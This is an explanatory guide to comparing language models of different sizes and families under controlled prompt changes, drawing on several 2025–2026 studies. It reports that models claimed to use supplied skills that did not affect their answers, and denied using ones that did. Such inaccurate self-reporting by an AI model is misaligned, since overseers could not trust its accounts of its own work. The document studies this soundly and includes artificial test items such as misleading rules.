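# How to compare reasoning models of different sizes and families under controlled changes to the prompt

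## What a paired prompt comparison can show

In a paired prompt comparison, researchers give a language model the same problem more than once and change one part of the prompt between runs. They might add a procedure for solving the problem, reword that procedure, or replace it with a faulty one, and then compare the answers. The results are fairly easy to interpret for a single model. Most mistakes happen when researchers compare different models, but much of the interest lies in those comparisons, such as whether a small model depends on added text more than a large one, or whether two developers' models react differently to the same bad advice.

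*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning models as language models that explicitly generate their thinking before the final answer, and finds no obvious difference in structure between them and earlier chat models. They differ mostly in training. In the recipe that *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems, and reinforcement learning on the results encourages a long chain of thought (written intermediate steps) before the answer. A change to the prompt therefore affects the final answer partly through a long text that the model writes itself, and that text can differ on every run.

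Parameter count, the number of numerical weights that training adjusts, is the usual measure of a model's size. Models from one developer that share an architecture and most of their training form a family. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) uses the word for models that range in parameter count but share similar pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. To isolate size, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compares Gemma-3-27B with Gemma-3-4B, which has the same recipe at less than a sixth of the size. The same paper describes Qwen3-8B as belonging to the same family as its larger Qwen model but having a different training mix, so a shared brand name doesn't guarantee similar training.

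### One problem in three conditions

The text whose influence the experiment tests is the supplied material: a procedure, a hint, a theorem, a named skill. Each version of the prompt is a condition, and all conditions use the same problems. In the no-material baseline the model gets the problem alone. Take this invented example:

> Every dorrin is a falk. Every falk is quiet. Every dorrin is striped. Every selk is striped. No selk is quiet. Mira is a dorrin. True or false: Mira is quiet.

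The nonsense words keep a model from recalling the answer instead of deriving it. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used nonsense words in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, a study of twelve models. The three prompts differ only in what accompanies the problem.

| Condition | Supplied material | Where the material can lead |
|---|---|---|
| No-material baseline | None | The model has to find its own route |
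| Correct rule | "Forward Rule: if every A is a B and x is an A, conclude that x is a B. Never reason from B back to A." | Dorrin, so falk, so quiet: true |
| Misleading rule | "Forward Rule: if every A is a B and x is an A, conclude that x is a B. You may also reason from B back to A." | Dorrin, so striped, so selk, so not quiet: false |

"True" is the right answer in every row. The misleading rule introduces a wrong line of reasoning but leaves the right one available, so a model can read the whole text, apply the valid half and still answer "true". An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the material. Similarly, a model that already reasons forward at baseline will answer "true" with or without the correct rule, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that followed the rule from one that did not need it.

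### Help, dependence, and the part that matters

People often confuse three questions: whether the material helps, whether the answer depends on it, and which part of it produces the effect. Each question needs its own comparison.

The accuracy change shows whether the material helps. It is accuracy with the material minus accuracy at the no-material baseline, in percentage points. If a model gets 120 of 200 problems right alone and 132 when the prompt includes the correct rule, the accuracy change is +6 points.

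The reliance rate measures dependence as the share of problems whose final answer, right or wrong, changes when the experimenter adds the material. Some answers also change on an identical rerun, so the raw share overstates dependence. The 6-point gain above could come from 12 problems that turned from wrong to right while every other answer stayed the same. It could equally come from 56 that turned right and 44 that turned wrong, in which case half of all the answers changed. A change from wrong to right is a helpful flip, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful one. Usage of the term varies. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which pairs 677 school-level word problems with reworded versions, counts only changes from right to wrong as flips, so its count leaves out answers that the new wording corrected.

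How much a model's answers depend on its reasoning can differ from how much that reasoning helps. To measure dependence, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence, asked for the answer at that point, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil-service examination, yet answers depended on the reasoning more on LogiQA than on any of the other seven tasks except AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Two other tasks, MMLU and HellaSwag, had identical dependence scores, but reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points on MMLU and lowered it by 4.7 on HellaSwag. The experiment tested the model's own reasoning rather than supplied text, but in both cases an accuracy change is a net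 figure, so the same figure can result from few or many changed answers.

To find out which part of the material matters, the experimenter compares conditions that all contain some material. In the example, the material has a name ("Forward Rule"), content (the instruction itself) and the wording of that content.

- For wording, compare the correct rule with a paraphrase of it.
- For the name, compare it with a name swap: the same instruction under another procedure's name, such as "Contradiction Check".
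- For content, compare it with a content swap: the instructions for checking contradictions, under the heading "Forward Rule".

If the gain survives the name swap and disappears in the content swap, it comes from what the rule instructs. Comparison with the baseline alone can't show this, because adding the rule changes wording, name, content and prompt length all at once. Lanham and colleagues separated similar factors in chains of thought. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy nearly unchanged, which is evidence that the particular phrasing wasn't responsible for the benefit. Rows of dots up to the length of the longest reasoning sample brought no gain, which suggests that length alone wasn't responsible either. Inserting mistakes changed many answers on AQuA but few on the easier science questions, so how much the content mattered depended heavily on the task.

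### What pairing removes and what it leaves

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains with an exam analogy why it helps to use the same problems in every condition. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The 10-point difference means more if both take the same exam. Wang's analogy is about comparing two models, but the reasoning also applies to one model under two conditions.

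Write $y_i(c)$ for the result on problem $i$ in condition $c$, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with condition 0 as the baseline. Over $N$ problems the accuracy change is the average of $y_i(c) - y_i(0)$, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[y(c)] + \mathrm{Var}[y(0)] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[y(c), y(0)]\Big).$$

Both runs tend to get hard problems wrong and easy ones right, so the covariance is positive and the last term reduces the total. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 66% on 200 problems. If the two figures came from separate sets of 200 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, and a 6-point rise could easily be chance. If both runs use the same 200 problems, and 21 answers change from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, the standard error is about 2.7 points. Pairing does not reduce the other component that Wang separates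 out, the variation between runs of one model on one question. In Wang's measurements, that component is typically the larger of the two once the comparison is paired, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

Drawing new problems for each condition loses the advantage of pairing. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) tested thirteen models on grade-school word problems under four kinds of altered prompt. It used a new random sample of 56 problems for each experiment, assuming the samples would be about equally difficult. One problem in 56 is 1.79 percentage points, and several of the reported changes are exactly that size, so a slightly harder sample could account for an apparent difference between two kinds of alteration.

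Pairing by problem cancels what the two runs of one model have in common, but it cannot cancel anything specific to that model. Difficulty also depends on the model. The same 200 problems may be hard for one model and nearly trivial for another, and a correct rule can repair only answers that were wrong to begin with, so it has less room to help the second model. Models given the same problems may also receive different prompts. In one condition tested by Chatziveroglou and colleagues, the model under test wrote its own additional context, so each model received a different text.

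The clearest warning about paired comparisons comes from a dispute over model size. Lanham and colleagues tested one developer's models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and counted how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Each figure was a properly paired comparison within a model. On six of eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often. Above that size, the answers generally depended less on the reasoning, which they took as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully.

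Bentham and colleagues repeated the measurement on three openly available families and found a similar V-shaped curve in one of them, Pythia DPO. When they looked at why the smallest models changed so few answers, they found that many favoured a particular answer letter whatever the question. A model that picks "A" every time will give the same answer with and without reasoning, and so gets the same score as a strong model that was right both times. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, counted how often each model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that rate. The curve for Pythia DPO became much flatter. The corrected measure also followed accuracy closely ($R^2$ = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction), so it may not have measured anything beyond how good the models were at the task. In a second family, Llama 2, the trend with size survived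 the correction, so letter bias can't be the whole explanation. The paired figures alone could not have shown how much of the original curve was due to letter bias.

A model's consistency with itself can similarly distort the comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues gave tool-using models the same tasks in different languages and compared the sequences of actions. They ran every condition twice to measure how consistently each model behaved within one language. They then ranked four models by the raw gap between same-language and cross-language agreement, once with sampling randomness and once without. The two rankings were nearly opposite (rank correlation −0.80), and Qwen3-235B had the largest gap in one setting and the smallest in the other. A model that behaves inconsistently within one language has little agreement to lose when the language changes. Without sampling randomness, the gap correlated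 almost perfectly with self-consistency across the four models (r = 0.97).

### The difference between two differences

Whether model A responds more strongly than model B to supplied material is measured by the difference between their changes in accuracy. Each model's change is its accuracy with the material minus its accuracy at baseline, and the difference is model A's change minus model B's.

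$$D = (\mathrm{Acc}_{A,c} - \mathrm{Acc}_{A,0}) - (\mathrm{Acc}_{B,c} - \mathrm{Acc}_{B,0})$$

If the correct rule takes model A from 60% to 75% and model B from 90% to 96%, then $D$ is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. With a misleading rule, both models' changes will often be negative, and a positive $D$ then means that model A lost less. Statisticians call $D$ a model-by-condition interaction, and any claim that size or family affects how a model responds to a prompt change is a claim about this kind of interaction.

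Studies often don't test whether a prompt change affects some models more than others. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave thirteen models of different sizes either a correct partial solution or a corrupted one, on 100 problems for each type of corruption, and identified the most susceptible models from the drop in accuracy. Measuring each model's drop separately does not test whether any two drops differ by more than chance. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how models infer what a speaker means, directly tests whether the effect of the test language on accuracy depends on the models' origin. The estimated interaction stayed positive and significant when the analysis left out each model in turn, so no single model was responsible for it.

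Even a correctly computed $D$ can mislead, in at least five ways:

- Different starting accuracy gives the same points a different meaning: model A's 15 points above remove 37.5% of its baseline errors and model B's 6 points remove 60%, which reverses the order.
- Different noise matters because a model that often changes its answer on an identical rerun will show changes that the condition did not cause.
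- Different training can pass for an effect of size, since developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, that is, by training them on the outputs of a large one, a route that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes for DeepSeek's R1.
- Different run settings can handicap one model only, as when reasoning and answer have to share a single limit on output length, or when a model goes on reasoning after the experimenter has switched reasoning off, both of which *ReasonLab* (2026) had to deal with.
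- Conditions can differ in more than the experimenter intended, because any added rule also lengthens the prompt, and reasoning degrades as the input grows even below a model's context limit, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes.

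## A published seven-condition study

Hu and colleagues ran seven versions of each prompt on twelve models, so their data are unusually useful for comparing models. Their paper is a preprint from July 2026, and its figures have not been peer reviewed. It studies skills, which are named sets of written instructions that a developer gives an AI agent to load when a task calls for them. Developers who want to know whether an agent used a skill usually read its visible reasoning or ask it. Hu and colleagues tested whether those signs agree with what happens to the answer when they remove the skill.

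### The problems and the models

A program generated the 300 true-or-false logic problems. Each gives facts and rules about invented categories. In one problem, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling, and every shumpusling is loud, so the answer is "true". That proof has two links between categories, which makes it a depth-2 problem. The set has 60 problems at each of five depths (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10). The right answer is "true" for half of the problems and "false" for the rest, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

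The problems follow the style of *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), which generated questions from a small artificial world written in formal logic so that a program could check each step of a model's reasoning. InstructGPT and GPT-3, the models it tested, were good at single deductions but had trouble choosing a route when several valid steps were available. Hu and colleagues added a trap that involves an invalid step. Each problem has three side chains that connect to the main chain and end in the opposite answer. A model that applies every rule from left to right avoids them, but one that reads a particular connecting rule backwards enters a chain to the wrong answer. In the earlier example, which has the same design, reasoning backwards leads to the conclusion that a striped dorrin is a selk. A checking program confirmed the answer, the proof and the trap for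 every problem.

The other 283 problems are competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Before running any model, Hu and colleagues shuffled the problems within each of five difficulty levels and took up to 60 per level. These problems have no built-in trap, and the supplied procedure may not be needed to solve them. They test whether the logic results carry over to more natural problems.

Six of the twelve models have openly available weights. Three are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other three are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (DSR1) models of the same sizes, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen models. The remaining six are OpenAI's nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Their names rank them by size within a generation but don't give parameter counts. Qwen2.5-Instruct and GPT-4.1 are ordinary chat models, but the logic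 prompt requires a derivation before the answer, so all twelve models produce some reasoning. All twelve did the logic problems, and six also did the mathematics.

The newest of the twelve models are GPT-5.4 mini and nano. Willison (2026) reported their release on 17 March 2026 in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*. Both developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, have released newer models since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a frontier model and a more economical one for everyday work, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers a Qwen model two generations after the ones in the study. The results below are therefore evidence about how to compare models, but a poor guide to which current model responds best to a skill.

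### The seven conditions

Every skill in the study has a displayed name, a purpose, a description of when it applies, a procedure, a list of forbidden shortcuts and an output format. No skill contains the answer to a problem. The main logic skill is Forward Chaining, which allows reasoning from A to B but not from B to A. In a related skill, Contradiction Checking, the model starts from a candidate answer and tries to derive the opposite from the same facts and forward rules. The model should revise the answer if it succeeds and keep it otherwise.

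| Condition | Displayed name | Supplied procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None (the no-material baseline) | None | None |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | The original one-way procedure |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure in other words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The original layout plus a corrupted rule that permits reasoning from B back to A |
| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | The Forward Chaining procedure |
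| Content swap | Forward Chaining | The Contradiction Checking procedure |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure that doesn't apply to the task |

The irrelevant skill is a properly written procedure for another kind of problem. If it raised accuracy as much as the correct skill, the gain would have to come from something the two texts share, such as their length or orderly layout. The content swap is milder than it may appear, because Contradiction Checking is also a sound method for these problems. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues built the same conditions around the Problem Decomposition skill.

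Within each model and subject, everything else stayed the same, including the rest of the prompt, the way the model generated text and the limits on length. Each model answered each problem once without a skill, and Hu and colleagues compared all six skill conditions with that one answer. A difference between, say, the name swap and the content swap therefore can't come from different baselines. But an accidental error in the baseline run counts as a change in every condition where the model gets the problem right, so a model's six reliance rates are not independent.

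### Why the question about use comes last

The first prompt contains the problem and the skill but does not mention that a question about the skill will follow. After storing the model's reasoning and final answer, the researchers send a second request that lists the displayed names of the skills in that condition. They ask the model to sort these into used and unused, and forbid it from solving the problem again or revising its answer. The reply is the model's stated use, its own claim about whether it used the supplied material.

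This order keeps the question about skills from affecting the reliance rate. A model that expects to explain its use of a skill might apply the skill more carefully, or mention it just for the sake of it. At baseline, the model gets the same question with an empty list of skills, so any skill it names is invented.

A model asked about the skill after answering might claim to have used it only because it was asked. Hu and colleagues checked this by requesting the answer and the claim together in a single output. The twelve models still claimed use in 98–100% of cases, so the separate question did not produce the high rate of claims.

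### Results on the logic problems

The table covers six of the twelve models. Each cell after the baseline accuracy gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the reliance rate. Unreadable answers count as wrong for accuracy and are excluded from the reliance rate.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Correct | Misleading | Name swap | Content swap | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
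| Qwen-7B | 48% | −5 / 29% | −1 / 33% | +2 / 34% | −1 / 32% | −2 / 44% |
| Qwen-14B | 57% | +17 / 29% | +15 / 30% | +16 / 31% | +1 / 26% | +1 / 31% |
| DSR1-32B | 71% | +3 / 20% | +2 / 15% | +4 / 15% | +1 / 16% | −3 / 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | −1 / 1% | −19 / 19% | −1 / 1% | 0 / 0% | −1 / 1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 / 56% | +46 / 52% | +43 / 48% | +7 / 11% | +2 / 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 / 56% | +50 / 54% | +50 / 53% | −1 / 14% | 0 / 10% |

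The two GPT-5.4 models and Qwen-14B gained a lot from the correct skill, and all three kept nearly the whole gain when the same procedure appeared under the name Contradiction Checking. When the other procedure appeared under the name Forward Chaining, the gain shrank to 7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and disappeared for the other two. The paraphrase raised accuracy by 14 points for Qwen-14B, 47 for GPT-5.4-nano and 56 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the exact wording mattered little. The irrelevant skill hardly changed accuracy for any of the three, so the mere presence of a well-organised skill does not explain the gains.

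The contrast is clearer in the counts of individual changed answers, or flips. On a true-or-false problem, every flip is either from wrong to right (helpful) or from right to wrong (harmful). In the name swap, GPT-5.4-mini had 155 helpful flips and 4 harmful ones. In the content swap, it had 19 helpful and 22 harmful, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.755). GPT-5.4-nano had 26 helpful and 6 harmful flips in the content swap, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). Some benefit in the content swap is expected, since Contradiction Checking also directs the model to reason with forward rules.

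Qwen-14B's results show why the two numbers in each cell should be read together. Its reliance rate was 29% with the correct skill and 31% with the irrelevant one, so the two skills look equally influential on that measure. But accuracy rose 17 points with the correct skill and only 1 point with the irrelevant one. The correct skill corrected several times as many answers as it made wrong, while the irrelevant skill corrected about as many as it made wrong. Qwen-7B changed 29% to 44% of its answers across the conditions in the table, the most with the irrelevant skill, but its accuracy never moved more than 5 points. Its baseline accuracy of 48% is about what guessing would give, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model near chance may react to small prompt changes regardless of their content.

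Surprisingly, eleven of the twelve models did about as well with the misleading skill, which contains a corrupted rule, as with the correct one. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models apply a skill selectively. As in the dorrin example, the misleading skill still includes a sound procedure that models can use. The corrupted rule clearly hurt only GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on the task, which got essentially every problem right at baseline and dropped to 81%. It may have followed the bad permission more literally than the others did. But it also had almost no wrong answers for the sound part of the skill to correct, whereas in weaker models such corrections could have offset some of the harm.

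The strangest results are the baselines of the GPT-5.4 models, which scored 39% and 29% on a task where random guessing would get 50%. All of their answers were readable, so formatting isn't the cause. A fixed preference for one answer doesn't explain the scores either, because the labels are balanced and such a preference would still get 50%. GPT-5.4-mini was right on only 59 of the 150 problems whose answer was "false" and 27 of the 150 whose answer was "true". One would expect such systematic errors if the side chains were misleading the model, though Hu and colleagues note that one can't tell from the scores alone which chain it followed.

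These baselines also fit poorly with OpenAI's own measurements. *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5 mini scored 81.6%. On the logic problems, however, GPT-5 mini was 61 points ahead of GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 nano at its highest reasoning effort and GPT-5 mini at "high"; this setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Hu and colleagues report no such setting for any GPT model. If the GPT-5.4 models ran with little or no thinking, the gains of 49 and 52 points show what a written procedure adds to a model that barely reasons on its own. The gains might be far smaller with more thinking.

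The claim that content matters more than the name therefore rests mainly on three of the twelve models, the only ones that gained more than 5 points from the correct skill. Two of those three are the GPT-5.4 models, whose baselines are unexplained. The other nine gained too little for the swaps to show what caused the gain. The evidence from the three is consistent and, for the GPT-5.4 pair, very strong statistically, but it can't establish that models in general respond this way. The effect also shows no simple trend with size. The correct skill changed accuracy by −5, +17 and 0 points in the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models.

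### Results on the mathematics problems

Accuracy barely changed on the mathematics problems. The six models started between 77% and 87%, and changes across all six skill conditions ranged from −2 to +5 points. The misleading skill produced one of the two largest gains, +5 points in DSR1-14B, which is hard to explain by the skill's content. GPT-5.4-nano gained 49 points from the correct skill in logic but only 1 point in mathematics, where its baseline was 78%.

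Some answers still changed, with reliance rates from 6% to 20%. These rates were about as high for irrelevant skills as for correct ones. Qwen-14B, for example, changed 15% of its answers with the correct skill and 18% with the irrelevant one. In mathematics, a wrong answer can also change to a different wrong answer, which raises reliance without affecting accuracy. Since no version of the skill produced a substantial gain, this part of the study cannot test whether effects depend on the skill's name or its content. Hu and colleagues use it mainly for their other question, whether a model's claims about a skill match the skill's effect.

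### Stated use against measured dependence

With the correct logic skill, all twelve models claimed to have used it on at least 97% of the problems, but the share of answers that depended on it ranged from 1% to 56%. GPT-5-mini claimed use every time, although the skill changed only about 1% of its answers. Hu and colleagues call a claim of use with no change in the answer "performative use", and a changed answer with no claim of use "silent uptake". Qwen-14B showed silent uptake on the problem about Alex. It answered "false" without a skill and "true", the correct answer, with the irrelevant Problem Formalization skill, which it then listed as unused. Across all the logic problems, it never claimed to have used that skill, but 31% of its answers changed.

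Both labels treat a changed answer as the test of whether a model used a skill, which is disputable. GPT-5-mini may have followed Forward Chaining step by step on every problem and reached the same answer it would have reached without it, in which case its claims were true. Qwen-14B may have been right that it didn't apply Problem Formalization, if the extra text only changed an answer that was already unstable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer cannot rule out a similar procedure learned in training, and that a changed one shows only that the answer was sensitive to the text. Their data support the more limited conclusion that an observer can't tell from a model's claim whether removing the skill would have changed the answer.

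The name swap adds evidence that a model's claims and its behaviour respond to different things. When the heading changed from Forward Chaining to Contradiction Checking, Qwen-14B's rate of claimed use fell from 100% to 71%, while its accuracy gain fell only from 17 points to 16.

Hu and colleagues also tried to detect dependence from a single run, without the baseline answer for comparison. They tested four signals on 3,600 logic runs:

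- the model's own claim of use
- the phrase "forward chain" in its reasoning
- the similarity between its reasoning and the text of the skill
- the verdict of another language model that read both

The skill changed the answer in 34% of the runs. Among the runs that each signal flagged, the answer had changed in 31% to 37%, so no signal did much better than picking runs at random. The model's own claim flagged 95% of all runs, while the key phrase flagged only 7%.

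The last part of the study tests teams instead of single models. Several copies of a model take roles such as finding facts, applying rules and verifying, and one copy combines their work. Only one member receives the skill. In the Qwen-14B team, removing the skill from that member changed 33% of the final answers on 150 logic problems, and the team named both the right skill and the member who had it in almost none of those cases. Teams that had received no skill usually named one anyway, in 95–100% of cases for eleven of the twelve models and 59% for DSR1-7B. Working in a team could also weaken a skill's effect. For GPT-5.4-nano, the same skill changed over half of the single model's answers but 11% of the team's.

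### The limits that the authors concede

The main limitation the study acknowledges is that each model answered each problem only once per condition. For the open models, Hu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. For OpenAI's models, they set the sampling randomness to zero where the service allowed it and otherwise kept the provider's default. They note that answers can vary even under fixed settings, but they did not measure how much. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the problems 10,000 times, which shows how much the results might change with other problems of the same kind, but not with a second run on the same ones. For example, GPT-5.4-nano gained 49 points with the correct skill and 43 with the name swap, and this 6-point difference could be a small effect of the name or a difference between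 two runs.

The study also covers only two subjects, logic and mathematics. The logic problems have answers known with certainty and a trap that makes the procedure matter, but they are artificial. The mathematics problems are natural, but the procedure made almost no difference to accuracy on them. Neither set resembles the work developers usually write skills for, such as programming tasks with many steps and no single final answer.

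Finally, Hu and colleagues fixed the text of each skill before the experiment and put it directly into the prompt, whereas a working agent may have to choose a skill from a library, and may combine several or revise them as it goes. Their proposed next step is to test agents that adapt over a long period.

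## Writing the conditions and checking them

A mistake in one condition reaches every model, but it may not affect them all equally. A badly worded rule will lower the performance of a model that follows instructions literally more than that of one that infers the intended meaning, and the difference will look like a finding about the models. Researchers should therefore write and check each text before the comparison, then send it unchanged to every model.

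| Condition | What changes | What stays fixed | Check before comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model receives a sound procedure | The problem, the other instructions, the answer format | Following the procedure gives the right answer on every problem |
| Paraphrase | The wording | The name, and every step the procedure permits or forbids | The two versions imply each other |
| Misleading | One rule | The name, the layout, the other rules | The false rule leads to a specific wrong answer |
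| Name swap | The displayed name | The procedure | The old name appears nowhere in the text |
| Content swap | The procedure | The displayed name | The new procedure's effect under its own name |
| Irrelevant | The procedure and its subject | Length, layout, position in the prompt | No step applies to the problem |

### Correct material

The correct procedure has to be right for each problem it accompanies, and advice that is good in general can be wrong for a particular problem. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested nine model configurations on 56 data-science tasks, with and without a skill. A coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written one skill for each of four kinds of work. One data-preparation task required filling in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes recommended copying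 the previous value forward if less than 30% of a numeric column was missing, and writing "UNKNOWN" in capitals. When the prompt included those notes, the output followed them instead of the task's instructions and failed.

The pass rate on data preparation was 57.1% without a skill and 50.8% with the full skill. Adding a sentence that gave the task priority over the skill raised the rate only to 51.6%. The sample is too small to establish that the skill did harm, but the same text was correct for some problems and misleading for others. Where the text is misleading, a model that follows instructions closely would score worse for doing so.

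Researchers can check the procedure by following it mechanically on every problem. A program can do this for logic and arithmetic. For other tasks, someone who did not write the procedure can work through a sample using only the procedure. The text also must not give away an answer, including through a worked example that closely resembles a test problem. Huang finalised the task prompts and reference answers before generating the skills, so nobody could adjust the tasks to suit the skills.

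The material should also help at least one model before anyone draws conclusions from its failure to help others. Huang found no significant gain from the full skill or any shortened version, and average pass rates in the five main conditions ranged only from 67.3% to 68.5%. But the study had no expert-written skill, so the skills may have been poor, or no skill would have helped on these tasks. Testing the skills on a model outside the comparison that fails many of the problems would help distinguish between these explanations.

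Shortened versions of a skill are easier to interpret if the experimenter makes them by deleting whole sections of the full text, as Huang did. Asking the writer model for a new, shorter skill would also change the wording of the remaining sections. However, Huang had only one skill for each kind of work, so a conclusion about worked examples, for instance, rests on four texts. Two or three independently written skills for each kind would show whether an effect comes from the method or from one particular text.

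### Paraphrases

A paraphrase should change the wording but keep the meaning. Researchers often ask a language model to write it, and the result can read well but make a different claim. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) started from 103 theorems in Mathlib, a library of mathematics with proofs checked by the program Lean. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, for example by reversing a comparison, spelling out a definition or replacing a logical connective. Its instructions were to preserve the exact logical content and truth value. Nine models, including GPT-4o, then judged the statements true or false. Since every theorem was true, any answer of "false" counted as an error.

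By one theorem, a number that divides both *m* and *n* also divides their sum. GPT-4o rewrote this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". "Exactly when" means "if and only if", so the new version also implies that any number dividing the sum must divide each part. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Thomas and Thomas verified this counterexample in Lean. Claude, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek all correctly answered "false" but were marked wrong.

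Seven of the fifteen connective rewordings that Thomas and Thomas audited contained this error. The average failure rate on such rewordings across four models was 22.2%, but it fell to about 11% without the seven faulty items, so about half of the apparent weakness came from the test. Fifteen items are a small sample, and the two annotators agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.47).

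Other rewordings failed for different reasons. One dropped the context that limited a theorem to real numbers. The square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number for real numbers but not for complex ones, and Claude gave this as its reason for answering "false".

FormInv reworded the statements that models had to judge, but the same mistake could do more damage in supplied material. The Forward Rule in the dorrin example permits only the step from A to B. A writer might shorten it to "x is a B exactly when x is an A", which also permits the step from B back to A, the false rule of the misleading condition. A model that followed the shortened rule would lose accuracy and appear oversensitive to wording.

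Bad paraphrases can also change how models rank. Thomas and Thomas looked for them with a vote among models, flagging a rewording if at least six of nine models, or three of four, answered the original correctly and the rewording incorrectly. On 129 groups of problems from MathCheck, an existing mathematics benchmark, the four-model vote flagged four rewordings. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had given the expected answer to three of the four while most of the other models had not. The four models had been only one problem apart from each other, so a few bad items were enough to reorder them.

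The vote costs under $10 but has two weaknesses. It misses an error when the models still give the expected answer. Thomas and Thomas read the MathCheck items by hand and found one that the vote had not flagged, although its literal meaning changed a person's weight from 498 to 998. The vote can also mistake a weakness that the models share for a fault in the text. One flagged rewording changed half an hour a day to 30 minutes a day, which is the same length of time, but all four models failed to convert the units, so the mistake may have been theirs. The vote should therefore use models other than the ones being compared. Otherwise, dropping the items that most of them fail could remove the failures the study is meant to measure.

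A reasonable validation procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a writer model from outside the tested families. A model may find its own phrasing, or that of a close relative, easier to follow. GPT-4o was both a writer and a test subject in FormInv. For a further set of false statements, Claude wrote the rewordings, but the two models tested on them were also Claude models.
2. Ask an independent checker whether the original implies the paraphrase and, separately, whether the paraphrase implies the original. The divisibility error passes the reverse test, because a two-way claim implies the one-way claim, and fails only the forward one. A proof checker is best for formal statements, and a model other than the writer can do the rest. For a procedure, compare the lists of steps that each version permits and forbids.
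3. Have two people read a random sample independently, along with every item that contains a connective, a negation, or a word such as "all" or "some". Record how often they agree before they discuss the items. Expert reading can still miss errors. One bad FormInv item left out the condition that made its theorem true, although the protocol called for an expert to check every item of that type.
4. Run the vote with outside models, and read whatever it flags. If an item turns out to be wrong, repair or drop it for all models.

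Models still differ in their sensitivity to wording after this cleaning. Thomas and Thomas took 43 theorems that every model got right in the original form and counted how many each model got wrong in at least one sound rewording. The share was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked each question eight times, most of Haiku's errors recurred, so random variation doesn't explain them. The paraphrase condition therefore measures each model's sensitivity to wording, and its effect won't necessarily be zero.

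The type of rewording also affects which model does better. On a set of 50 theorems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons ("0 is at most the square root of x" instead of "the square root of x is at least 0"), and GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse than Sonnet when definitions were spelled out. Sonnet's failure rate on reversed comparisons was only 8.3% on the full set of 103 theorems, so the exact gap is unreliable. But a study that used only one type of rewording could favour either model by accident.

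### Misleading material

Misleading material can contain a false rule, a false answer or a false claim of authority, and these test different things. For the problem about Mira, a false rule is "you may also reason from B back to A", which can do harm only if the model applies it. A false answer is "Mira is not quiet", which a model can copy without any reasoning. A false claim of authority is about the source, such as "a professor of logic approved this rule", and can accompany good or bad advice. If the prompt says that a professor endorses a wrong answer and the model gives that answer, one can't tell from that prompt alone whether the model deferred to the professor or would have copied any answer it saw. The effect of authority can be measured by running the same advice with and without the attribution.

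When a prompt includes a false rule, a stable score is informative only if the rule could have changed the answer. Hu and colleagues checked part of this in advance with a program, which confirmed that reading one particular rule backwards led to the wrong answer on every logic problem. The program could not show whether a model would read the rule that way, and in practice only GPT-5-mini clearly did, scoring 19 points below its baseline.

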